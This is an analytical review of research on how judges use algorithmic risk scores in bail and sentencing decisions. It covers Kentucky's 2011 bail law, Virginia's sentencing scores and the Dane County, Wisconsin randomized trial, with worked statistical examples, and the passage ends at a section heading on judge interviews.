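Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In spring 2011 its tool was a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, that scored each defendant from 0 to 24. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offense. The officer could also mention whether the defendant's risk level was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the score. The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

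Starting June 8, 2011, House Bill 463 required officers to report the risk level during that phone call. The law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

Megan Stevenson published the first study of the law's effects in 2018, using records of more than a million criminal cases. She found that judges clearly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants who got out of jail rose only slightly. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Dropping the money requirement can have little effect on releases because some defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway. A researcher who measures reliance by changes in bail terms could therefore find much more of it than one who measures changes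 in releases.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the same law using about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges gave 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants bail without money. Afterward, that share was about 15 percentage points higher, with no similar increase for high-risk defendants. A *difference-in-differences* comparison subtracts the change in the high-risk group from the change in the other group, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all defendants equally, such as pressure on judges to empty crowded jails.

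The comparison fails if something else changed in June 2011 for low- and moderate-risk defendants alone. This was a real danger because House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages and made other changes. For example, it directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which would have removed some minor cases from the judges' workload. Albright therefore excluded the offenses that the citation rule covered.

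She was less able to make up for the short period of data before the law. Kentucky had changed its scoring method in March 2011, which left less than three months of comparable earlier decisions. The two groups moved in parallel during those months, which is reassuring, but a gradual divergence would be hard to detect in so little data.

Introducing the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions in the cases it covered by 15 percentage points, from 31% to 46%. Judges still overrode it in more than half of those cases.

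The override rate depended partly on the risk score the state chose as its cutoff for recommending leniency. The law recommended bail without money for low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90% of the total, but judges had been granting it in only 32% of all cases. To match that existing practice, the law would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. Judges would then probably have overridden the recommendation far less often.

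### Virginia's sentences moved in both directions

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, used to recommend some low-risk offenders for diversion (an alternative to incarceration). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) evaluated its effect on felony sentences. Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, so judges responded to the score.

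The state wanted to reduce its prison population. The abstract of Stevenson's talk, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), reports no net reduction in incarceration, even though judges had been told explicitly that reducing it was the purpose.

As with net movement, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If 50 of 100 defendants get 14 months instead of 12 and the other 50 get 10, the average is still 12 months, although every sentence has changed. To see the effect, a researcher has to group defendants by score, including those sentenced before the score existed, whose scores the researcher has to calculate from the facts in their files.

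Stevenson and Doleac also report that judges appeared to use the scores less as the years passed. A study that stopped after the first year would therefore have overstated the lasting effect. But over a longer period other things can change too, including the judges, the laws and the mix of crimes. This makes a fading effect years after adoption harder to attribute to the tool than a jump in the month courts adopted it.

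Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the decline should ease fears of automation bias. The decline is evidence against the idea that judges defer more as they get used to a tool. It is weaker evidence that judges check the score, because sentencing data can't show whether those who still followed it in later years had read the rest of the file.

Judges systematically departed from the recommendations by being lenient toward young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend and the score counts their age against them. Stevenson and Doleac point out that courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they see them as less blameworthy. A judge who departs from the score for this reason hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) say the deviations suggest that judges had other objectives.

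According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, marital status, employment and race also predicted deviations, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences relative to the recommendation. The reviewers suggest bias against an out-group as a possible cause. The pattern could also partly reflect facts that the judges knew and the researchers didn't. Strictly following the recommendations would not have guaranteed equal treatment either, since Stevenson's abstract reports racial disparities in the score itself.

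Statewide averages also hide large differences between judges. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, describe wide variation in how far judges followed the recommendations. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* likewise found "highly variable" use of risk assessment in Virginia's sentencing data. A defendant can therefore learn little from a state average about whether a score affected their sentence.

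### The difference between 13 points and 14

House Bill 463 required officers to report the risk level and, at the same time, attached a recommendation to that level. The before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. Judges may have become more lenient because they learned more about the defendants or because the law recommended leniency.

Albright separated the two by looking at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are almost equally risky according to the checklist, but after June 2011 only those with 13 had a recommendation of bail without money. A *regression discontinuity* design, which measures how far decisions jump at such a line, showed a jump of 12.7 percentage points in the share who got bail without money. Since that share was 16% for defendants with 14 points, falling just below the line made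 bail without money about 80% more likely.

The recommendation did not cause the whole jump, because other things also change at the cutoff. The table shows how outcomes change from just above the cutoff to just below it.

| What changes from 14 points to 13 | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | High to moderate | High to moderate |
| Share with a prior felony conviction | About 60% to 40% | About 60% to 40% |
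| Recommendation | None for either | None to bail without money |
| Increase in bail without money | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

The first two differences existed before and after the law, so subtracting one jump from the other should cancel them. The estimated effect of the recommendation is then 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the 16% baseline.

One complication is that officers didn't have to mention the risk level before the law. If they often left it out, the earlier jump is too small, and some of the 6.2 points come from judges hearing the level more often. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of the label, F the effect of the difference in felony records, and ω the share of cases before the law in which judges used the risk level. Then:

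- Jump after the law: R + L + F = 12.7
- Jump before the law: ωL + F = 6.5
- Difference: R + (1 − ω)L = 6.2

To estimate ω, Albright used the other cutoff on the scale, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate. The groups on either side of this cutoff get the same recommendation after the law, and neither gets one before it. The jump at the cutoff was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. Judges therefore seem to have responded to the label about 80% as strongly before the law (7.9/9.9), which suggests that they used it in roughly 80% of cases.

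With ω at 0.8, the size of the correction depends on L. If the label explains the whole pre-law jump and felony records explain none of it, L is 6.5/0.8 ≈ 8.1 points. The recommendation's own effect is then 6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1 ≈ 4.6 points, or 29% of the baseline. If the label has no effect at this line, the full 6.2 points remain. This range is close to the 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions that Albright reports for borderline cases.

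The 80% figure is uncertain. The 2.0-point difference behind it is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimates from before the law are noisy because they cover so few weeks. The correction also assumes that judges used the label equally often at both lines, and that judges who had ignored it responded like the others once they had to hear it.

The design would also fail if officers could influence which side of the cutoff a defendant fell on. For example, one item on the checklist is whether the defendant has a verified local address. If officers had tried harder to verify addresses for defendants they sympathized with once a recommendation depended on the result, the people with 13 points would have differed from those with 14 in ways that aren't in the records.

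The 9.9-point jump at the lower line means that people labeled "low" got bail without money more often than people with nearly the same score but a different label. Judges saw the labels but not the scores. If nothing else changes sharply at that line, some of their decisions depended on where an official had decided that low risk ends.

Mistakes in calculating a recommendation allow a similar comparison. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of such mistakes in sentencing guidelines. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, actual sentences moved in the same direction, although the facts of the crime were the same. A court that kept both the original and corrected scores could repeat this kind of study with a modern tool.

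### Why a recommendation matters to a judge who knows the risk

If a recommendation only conveys information, it shouldn't affect a judge who has already heard the risk level. A judge who knows that a defendant is moderate risk learns nothing new about the defendant from a recommendation of bail without money. Albright's alternative explanation is that the recommendation makes a release that ends badly less damaging to the judge, who can point to the law's recommendation.

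These invented numbers illustrate her model. Suppose half of the defendants with money bail stay in jail because they can't pay. The judge assigns a loss of 1 to jailing someone and a loss of 4 to a release without money that ends in misconduct (a new arrest or a missed court date). Money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and release without money has an expected loss of four times the probability of misconduct. The judge will require money when that probability is above 0.5/4 = 12.5%.

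If the recommendation shields the judge from some of the blame, the second cost might fall from 4 to 2.5, which would raise the threshold to 0.5/2.5 = 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk, who would previously have had to post money, now gets bail without it, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed. McLaughlin and Spiess's model, described earlier, covers the opposite case, in which a judge fears the blame for defying a recommendation to jail. They suggest that designers could withhold recommendations in borderline cases so that judges make more use of their own knowledge.

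Albright tested the information explanation on people charged with misdemeanors who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so being told their risk level should have made little difference. Yet their rate of bail without money rose by about 15 percentage points after the law.

That is good evidence that information doesn't explain everything. The evidence that blame is the main alternative explanation is less direct. Judges may also have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or they may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason, and the bail records would look the same. In another version of the abstract, Albright is a little more cautious, writing only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

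She does offer anecdotes about blame. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail later committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

Elections provide a more systematic test. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and pretrial misconduct changed little. This fits the blame explanation, because an election changes a judge's exposure to criticism without changing the information in a defendant's risk score.

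But judges could agree with the recommendation more often without relying on it more. A judge who wants to look tough before an election will jail more people with or without an algorithm, including some whom the algorithm recommends detaining. To find out whether reliance also rose, researchers would have to check whether detention rose more for defendants just above the cutoff than for nearly identical defendants just below it.

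### Nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done

None of this establishes whether the judges' decisions were good, because court records show misconduct only by defendants whom judges released. Judges' choices therefore determine which cases have a known outcome, which researchers call the *selective-labels problem*.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with the same score, releases 80 and jails 20. Of the 80 released, 16 (20%) commit misconduct. A simple way to estimate the rate for the jailed defendants is to assume that it would also have been 20%. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated strict adherence to Virginia's recommendations, they similarly assumed that people whom judges had incarcerated would have reoffended at the same rate as people with the same score who had been free. In their simulation, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call tentative, strict adherence led to shorter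 sentences, less incarceration and slightly more reoffending.

The assumption is wrong if judges use information that isn't in the data. The judge in the example may have jailed those 20 because something in the police report suggested a higher risk. In that case their true rate would be above 20%, and the simulation would understate the risk of releasing them.

Researchers can do better when a court assigns cases to judges at random, because each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. The table gives invented results for three judges who each received 100 defendants with the same score.

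| Judge | Released | Released defendants who committed misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 13 |
| Middle | 80 | 16 |
| Lenient | 90 | 19 |
| Projection if everyone were released | 100 | 22 |

Every ten additional releases add three cases of misconduct. Extending that trend to 100 releases gives 22 cases, so the estimated risk for the whole group is 22%. The 20 people the middle judge jailed would account for six of those cases, a rate of 30%.

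The last step is a projection, and it becomes less reliable the further the most lenient judge is from releasing everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, also compared judges who received cases at random. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they ran simulations with a range of assumptions about what the judges might have known. They estimated that an algorithm could cut misconduct by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates assume that the algorithm replaces the judge. Kentucky's small increase in releases shows that little of such a gain may remain when judges can override the algorithm.

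### Nine in ten judges did worse when they overruled the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) used near-random assignment to study whether bail judges' overrides of an algorithm's recommendations improved on what the algorithm would have achieved alone.

To illustrate the basic comparison, suppose there are 200 defendants, half in a low-risk group with a 10% misconduct rate and half in a high-risk group with a 40% rate. Researchers need the projection from the last table to estimate these rates because they include people whom judges jailed. An algorithm that releases 100 people would release the whole low-risk group, and ten of them would commit misconduct.

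A judge who also releases 100 people, but overrides the algorithm 40 times, might release 80 from the low-risk group and 20 from the high-risk group. If the judge picks people within each group no better than chance, the expected total is 80 × 10% + 20 × 40% = 16 cases of misconduct. That is six more than under the algorithm, with the same number of people jailed. To beat the algorithm, the judge needs to recognize which high-risk defendants are safer than they look and which low-risk defendants are more dangerous. If the 80 produce seven cases and the 20 produce two, the total is nine, one fewer than under the algorithm, and the overrides have helped.

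Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so the roughly 10% who improved on the algorithm may be only about six people.

The researchers collected details from case reports to find out what those few judges did differently. Those judges were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The less successful judges were significantly more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which isn't particularly predictive of misconduct. Both groups seem to have looked beyond the score, but only the more successful judges consistently used information that mattered. This explanation is suggestive at best because there were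 so few judges.

These results depend on several assumptions besides random assignment. One is that judges affect misconduct only through their choice of whom to release. If a strict judge also orders closer supervision for the people released, they may behave better because of it, and the projection across judges will be inaccurate. Another is that judges are trying to prevent the misconduct that researchers count. This is reasonable for bail, where judges are allowed to consider only what is relevant to the risk. It would be a poor assumption for Virginia's sentencing judges, because if a judge knowingly accepted a higher risk to be lenient toward a young defendant, that leniency would count as an error.

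Poor overrides also don't show how much a judge relies on the tool, since the judge might have made the same decisions without it. Angelova and colleagues measured whether judges override the tool in the right cases, which is one part of appropriate reliance.

### What 22 studies add up to

A meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies of what happened after courts or other agencies began using risk assessments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it found statistically significant odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending.

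The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds with the tool divided by the odds without it. If 40% of defendants went to jail without the tool, the odds were 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.63 gives 0.42, which corresponds to a jail rate of about 30%. If only 10% went to jail without the tool, the new rate would be about 6.5%. A fall from 40% to 30% would be a large change for a county jail, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the reductions as small.

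The quality of the studies is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect. More than half had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence overall as weak. Kentucky shows how such bias can arise, because the state adopted its recommendations in a law that was meant to reduce the number of people behind bars and that also told police to make fewer arrests. If other places also introduced scores as part of a wider reform, a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the scores with the effects of the other changes. Pooling many studies with this flaw would not correct the error, even though it would make the estimate more precise.

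In a later review of 21 articles, Lawson and colleagues (2024) found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently. They also criticized the lack of high-quality studies, so the finding partly reflects how little good research exists.

### The records a court would have to release

Albright needed information that many courts don't publish. Even Kentucky's Administrative Office of the Courts supplied only risk levels, not the points behind them, so she rebuilt each score from its components and a published list of weights. The table lists what outsiders would need to repeat these studies elsewhere.

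| Field | What it is for | Kentucky's records |
|---|---|---|
| Score and the facts behind it | Finding people near a cutoff and checking the arithmetic | Risk level and components, without the points |
| Recommendation and the rule in force that day | Counting agreement and overrides | Follows from the risk level and the date |
| What the judge saw or heard, and when | Confirming that the judge had the output before deciding | Missing |
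| Judge, and how the court assigned the case | Comparing judges who received similar cases | Identifies the judge |
| Decision, and whether the person left jail | Measuring what changed | Includes the first bail decision |
| Missed court dates and new arrests | Judging the quality of overrides | The state used such data to build its score |

A code that stays the same from case to case would allow the same comparisons as the judge's name, although in a county with only two or three judges it would do little to hide the judge's identity.

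Because the third field is missing, Albright had to estimate how often judges used the risk level before the law. If officers had noted when they reported the level and when the judge decided, she could have counted those calls.

Courts would also need to start keeping these records before they adopt a tool. A court that starts collecting data only when it adopts the tool will have no earlier decisions to compare with those made using it. Researchers can calculate the scores that the tool would have given in earlier cases if the court has kept files containing the facts the tool uses and the vendor has disclosed the formula.

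## A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, withheld the risk score in about half of its cases, so researchers could directly observe how judges decided without it. Researchers in Kentucky and Virginia had to estimate what judges would have done without a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Dane County study as the first randomized field trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The court combined the score, the PSA, with its local grid to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

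### Even and odd case numbers

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the clerk's office calculated the PSA for all of them. Staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the three scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next.

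The judge had other information in every case. A police officer's sworn statement described the incident, defense lawyers sometimes mentioned the defendant's job or family, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* that a single judge heard all the cases and sometimes learned some of the PSA's risk factors even without the printout.

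The court assigned cases this way for about 30 months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The analyses so far use cases from the first 12 months and follow each defendant for a year. They include only each defendant's first hearing, which leaves 1,891 cases.

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 | 705 |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 132 | 130 |
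| Cash bail above $1,000 | 106 | 113 |
| Defendant missed court | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent crime | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

The type of bail does not determine whether a defendant stays in jail. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, while some with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority has asked the jail to hold them. The judge could also impose monitoring, drug testing or a stay-away order, but the researchers left these conditions out, so the trial would have missed any effect the printout had on them.

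### Agreement with and without the printout

The judge ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, but equal totals don't establish that the printout made no difference. The PSA is a fixed formula, so the researchers also knew what it recommended in the odd-numbered cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the PSA's recommendations with the judge's decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

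| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Ordinary court records would have contained only the last column. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the treated group followed the PSA 70% of the time, but according to the counts, 70% is the rate without the printout.

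The printout raised agreement with the tool's recommendations by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0; 95% confidence interval about 2 to 10). When the tool recommended cash bail, the printout raised the share of defendants who got it from 43% to 52%. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the printout lowered the share who got cash bail from 15% to 11%. Some defendants therefore got harsher decisions and others got more lenient ones, and the two shifts nearly canceled out in the totals. On its own, the fall from 15% to 11% could be due to chance, so the overall rise in agreement is the firmer evidence.

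### Ten decisions toward the tool and ten away

Both main papers emphasize null results. Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterward, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The rise in agreement is still evidence that the judge didn't ignore the printout, and even a trial with no rise could not have established that the judge ignored it.

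Suppose a judge decides 100 cases and, without seeing the tool's recommendation, would make the decision it recommends in 70 of them. Seeing the recommendation changes 20 decisions, 10 toward it and 10 away from it.

| Effect of the output | Cases | Matches without it | Matches with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, judge agrees with the tool anyway | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Moves the decision away from the tool | 10 | 10 | 0 |
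| Moves the decision toward the tool | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| None, judge disagrees with the tool anyway | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The net effect is zero, but reliance is 20%. If half of the 20 changes were improvements and half were mistakes, the judge's error rate would also stay the same.

The same arithmetic limits what the real trial can show. Even ignoring sampling error, the counts are compatible with the printout having changed anywhere from about 5% to about 51% of decisions. A figure near the bottom of that range seems more likely, but the trial can't confirm it.

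If the printout moved no decisions away from the tool, it changed the judge's decision in roughly a fifth of the cases where judge and tool would otherwise have disagreed. This share is reliance under the narrower definition that Guo and colleagues use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment on bail predictions, run by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which people changed their answers in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. The similarity to the trial's 5.6 points is only suggestive, because the experiment counted individual changes and the trial measured a net difference.

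The trial also can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the facts printed with it. If the judge learned about an old conviction only from the printout and set cash bail because of it, that would count as an effect of the tool even if the judge never looked at the scores. A third group of cases, in which the judge got the criminal history without the scores or recommendation, would have separated the two.

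### Safe, preventable and risky defendants

A change in decisions is an improvement only if it affects the right people. Imai and colleagues therefore divide defendants by what they would do under each possible decision. For a choice between releasing and detaining someone, there are three groups:

- *Safe* defendants would not offend or miss court under either decision.
- *Preventable* defendants would do so only if released.
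- *Risky* defendants would do so either way.

A useful score should lead the judge to be stricter with preventable defendants and more lenient with safe ones. How the judge should treat risky defendants is less clear, because detention has drawbacks and doesn't prevent their misconduct.

Because the trial had three levels of bail, the researchers split the preventable group in two. Cash bail of up to $1,000 is enough to prevent misconduct by "easily preventable" defendants, while "preventable" defendants need a higher amount. For missed court dates, the researchers estimated that 67% of defendants were safe, 6% easily preventable, 7% preventable and 20% risky. If those estimates are right, cash bail could have changed attendance for only about 13% of defendants, so even a perfect score could do little to improve it. For new violent crime, they estimated that more than 90% were safe.

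Each defendant gets only one decision, so nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to. The researchers instead estimate the share of each group among people with similar records. Suppose that, among defendants of the same age with the same charges and history, 30% of those with signature bonds commit a new crime and 20% of those with cash bail do. Then 20% are risky, 10% are preventable and 70% are safe. Each of these defendants counts as 0.2 of a risky case, 0.1 of a preventable case and 0.7 of a safe one.

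The effect on each group is then a weighted average of the effects on different types of defendant. For example, there might be two equally common types. In the first, 90% are safe and 5% preventable, and the printout changes nothing. In the second, 50% are safe and 15% preventable, and the printout raises the use of cash bail by 8 points. The effect on preventable defendants is (5 × 0 + 15 × 8) / 20 = 6 points. The effect on safe defendants is (90 × 0 + 50 × 8) / 140, or about 3 points.

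Random assignment alone does not justify this calculation. It also requires four assumptions:

- The printout affects defendants' behavior only through the bail decision. This would be false if the judge told defendants their scores, or ordered monitoring because of them.
- Stricter bail never makes anyone more likely to offend or miss court. A defendant who commits a crime because of the financial strain of paying bail would violate this.
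- One case's assignment does not affect the decision in another.
- Among defendants with the same recorded characteristics and the same access to the printout, the judge's choice of bail is unrelated to how they would behave.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because the judge heard about defendants' jobs and families, which the researchers had no data on. Without this assumption, the method gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Imai and colleagues tested how much a violation would change the results by assuming that the judge's decisions and defendants' risk were still correlated, at 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3, after accounting for the data. The results were largely consistent, although those for women became very uncertain.

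Under the fourth assumption, defendants with the same recorded characteristics are interchangeable, so differences between groups come entirely from differences in those characteristics. The main analysis therefore can't show whether the printout helped the judge tell a safe defendant from a risky one when both looked the same on paper.

### Effects within each group, and by sex and race

For missed court dates and new crimes, Imai and colleagues found little overall effect in any of the four groups. For new violent crime, they found suggestive but inconclusive evidence that the printout led to harsher decisions for everyone except safe defendants. That is roughly what the PSA's designers would want for the preventable groups, whose violent crimes cash bail could prevent. If the printout had increased cash bail for those defendants, fewer violent crimes should have followed. There were 60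 with the printout and 49 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the printout helped judges prevent violent crime.

The counts by sex and race show where decisions shifted. The intervals in the last column use a simple comparison of the two groups.

| Defendants | Cash bail, printout withheld | Cash bail, printout shown | 95% interval for the change, in points |
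|---|---|---|---|
| Women (400) | 20.9% | 16.2% | −12 to +3 |
| Men (1,491) | 26.4% | 28.2% | −3 to +6 |
| White men (757) | 24.1% | 26.6% | −4 to +9 |
| Non-white men (734) | 28.7% | 29.9% | −5 to +8 |

All four intervals include zero. Among women, almost all of the change came from non-white women, whose cash bail orders fell from 17 of 81 to 6 of 73. Imai and colleagues considered these groups too small for separate estimates.

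The researchers also compared men and women in the same risk group. Even without the printout, the judge seemed more likely to order cash bail for men, and the printout appeared to widen this gap. The widening was statistically significant for new violent crime among defendants outside the safe group. The PSA doesn't use sex, so the widening must come from differences in men's and women's records or from how the judge used the printout. The same comparison between white and non-white men found no significant effect on the racial gap.

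None of these subgroup findings should carry much weight yet. The researchers examined three outcomes, four risk groups and several ways of dividing defendants, so a few striking results were likely even if the printout had no effect. One such result is that defendants aged 29 to 35 seemed to get harsher decisions with the printout, which nobody appears to have predicted.

### Counting errors nobody can see

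Ben-Michael and colleagues use a simpler standard that doesn't require the three groups. They call cash bail correct if the defendant would offend or miss court on a signature bond, and call a signature bond correct if the defendant would do neither. This avoids assuming that the judge's choice is unrelated to hidden risk. But cash bail for a risky defendant counts as correct even though it prevents nothing.

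Unnecessary cash bail still can't be observed directly because of the selective-labels problem. Random assignment gets around this because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to a larger share of these people in one group than in the other, a smaller share of them must be getting unnecessary cash bail in that group.

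Imai and colleagues counted 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) without the printout who got a signature bond and committed no new crime, and 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although its level in either group remains unknown. The share who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these changes reduced errors by about 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 9 points fewer errors to about 6 points more, so the printout could have helped noticeably or done some harm.

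Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and used a slightly updated dataset. They found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes, either overall or by sex or race, and they call their estimates relatively precise. In their data, 18% of defendants missed court, compared with 29% in the earlier paper, so the two papers' error rates for that outcome are not comparable.

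They also checked whether the printout made the judge better at choosing when to override the tool, and found no significant improvement. The judge agreed with the recommendations more often when given the printout, but there is no clear sign that the changes were in the right cases.

### The judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, but the trial still provides much of the evidence needed to compare the tool with the judge. In the group without the printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool would have recommended cash bail. Researchers know how those people behaved, so they can tell whether the judge or the tool was right. In another 89 cases, the judge ordered cash bail and the tool would have recommended a signature bond, and researchers don't know which was right. They can still calculate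 upper and lower limits on the difference in errors by assuming first that the tool was right in all 89 cases, and then that the judge was. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow these limits by using data from the groups with and without the printout.

| Comparison | Total errors | Unnecessary cash bail | Signature bond followed by misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the score, compared with judge alone | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
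| Score alone, compared with judge alone | Significantly more for new violent crime | Substantially more | Generally no significant difference |

The excess of unnecessary cash bail was especially large for non-white defendants. The difference was not significant for white defendants or for women when the outcome was a missed court date or a new crime.

Whether the judge is preferable to the tool depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as one signature bond that ends in a missed date. Below that ratio, the data did not clearly show which was better. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

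This comparison tests Dane County's grid as much as the PSA. The grid recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge ordered it for about 25%. If local officials had set a higher cutoff for cash bail, the same scores would have led to fewer unnecessary cash bail orders, but probably also to more misconduct by defendants released on signature bonds.

The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the score would help. When the outcome was new crime, their best rule was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag. Following that rule instead of never showing the score would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point.

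Ben-Michael and colleagues separately gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more errors. This result covers one model prompted in one way, and because no judge saw the model's answers, it is not evidence about judges' reliance on generative AI.

### One judge's first year

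With 1,891 cases, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point change in the share of defendants who got cash bail. It was much less able to detect changes in rare outcomes. New violent crime would have had to rise from about 5% to about 8% for the same chance of detection. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as reasonably powered, meaning large enough to detect effects of a relevant size, which is fair for some questions, such as the effect on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to design a better recommendation rule from the same data. The results were too noisy, so their method kept the existing rule.

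The 1,891 cases are around 40% of those in the trial, which implies a total of roughly 4,700. With the full data, researchers should be able to detect a change in cash bail of about 3.5 points, but the data would still cover only one judge. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied widely in how closely they followed recommendations, and this judge could be anywhere in that range. To learn about judges in general, researchers would need many judges, even if each heard fewer cases.

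Using one judge for both groups may also have made the effect look smaller than it was. Throughout the year, the judge saw printouts for some defendants and not for others. If the judge learned from the printouts to give more weight to a pending charge, for example, the judge could have done the same in the odd-numbered cases, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Imai and colleagues report evidence that assignments in earlier cases did not affect later decisions. Limiting the analysis to first arrests also helps, but the judge could still have learned gradually.

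The cases are also old, dating from the first year of the trial, and Dane County has since changed its grid. Judges in Virginia seemed to use the scores less over time, so this judge's early behavior may not have lasted either.

### The 2026 review, and why it does not cover generative AI

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rely heavily on the Dane County trial to conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They argue that the trial's null result implies the technology is "far from having a transformative impact on criminal justice".

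The first conclusion fits this trial well, since agreement rose by 5.6 points and the amount of cash bail barely changed. A trial with one judge is limited evidence for the claim about criminal justice as a whole. The reviewers say that high-quality studies have covered only a few tools in a small number of mostly American settings, and that they can't tell whether a different tool would have had a larger effect.

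The conclusion that judges did not over-rely on the tool is weaker than it may sound. To show that a judge does not over-rely on a tool, a researcher would have to find that when the tool was wrong, its output rarely led the judge into the same mistake. In Dane County, the researchers found no significant increase in errors, but their data could not rule out a modest one. The high override rates that the reviewers cite don't rule out over-reliance either, because a judge can override a tool often and still follow it when it is wrong.

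The review excludes software that generates documents, and the Dane County trial suggests why its conclusions may not apply to that software. The judge there had the police statement and could hear from both lawyers, so the PSA printout was only one of several things to consider, whereas a generated summary may replace the full motion. Any judge can also see that the PSA ignores a defendant's job and family, and can depart from it for that reason, but omissions in a generated memo are harder to spot.

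Those differences suggest that judges could rely more on generated text, but they could also rely less, for example if they have heard about invented citations and distrust everything the software writes. A court could test this with the trial's design by generating a memo with a proposed outcome for every motion, giving it to the judge only in even-numbered cases, and saving the memos it withholds.

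## Interviews and test cases: what judges say and what they do

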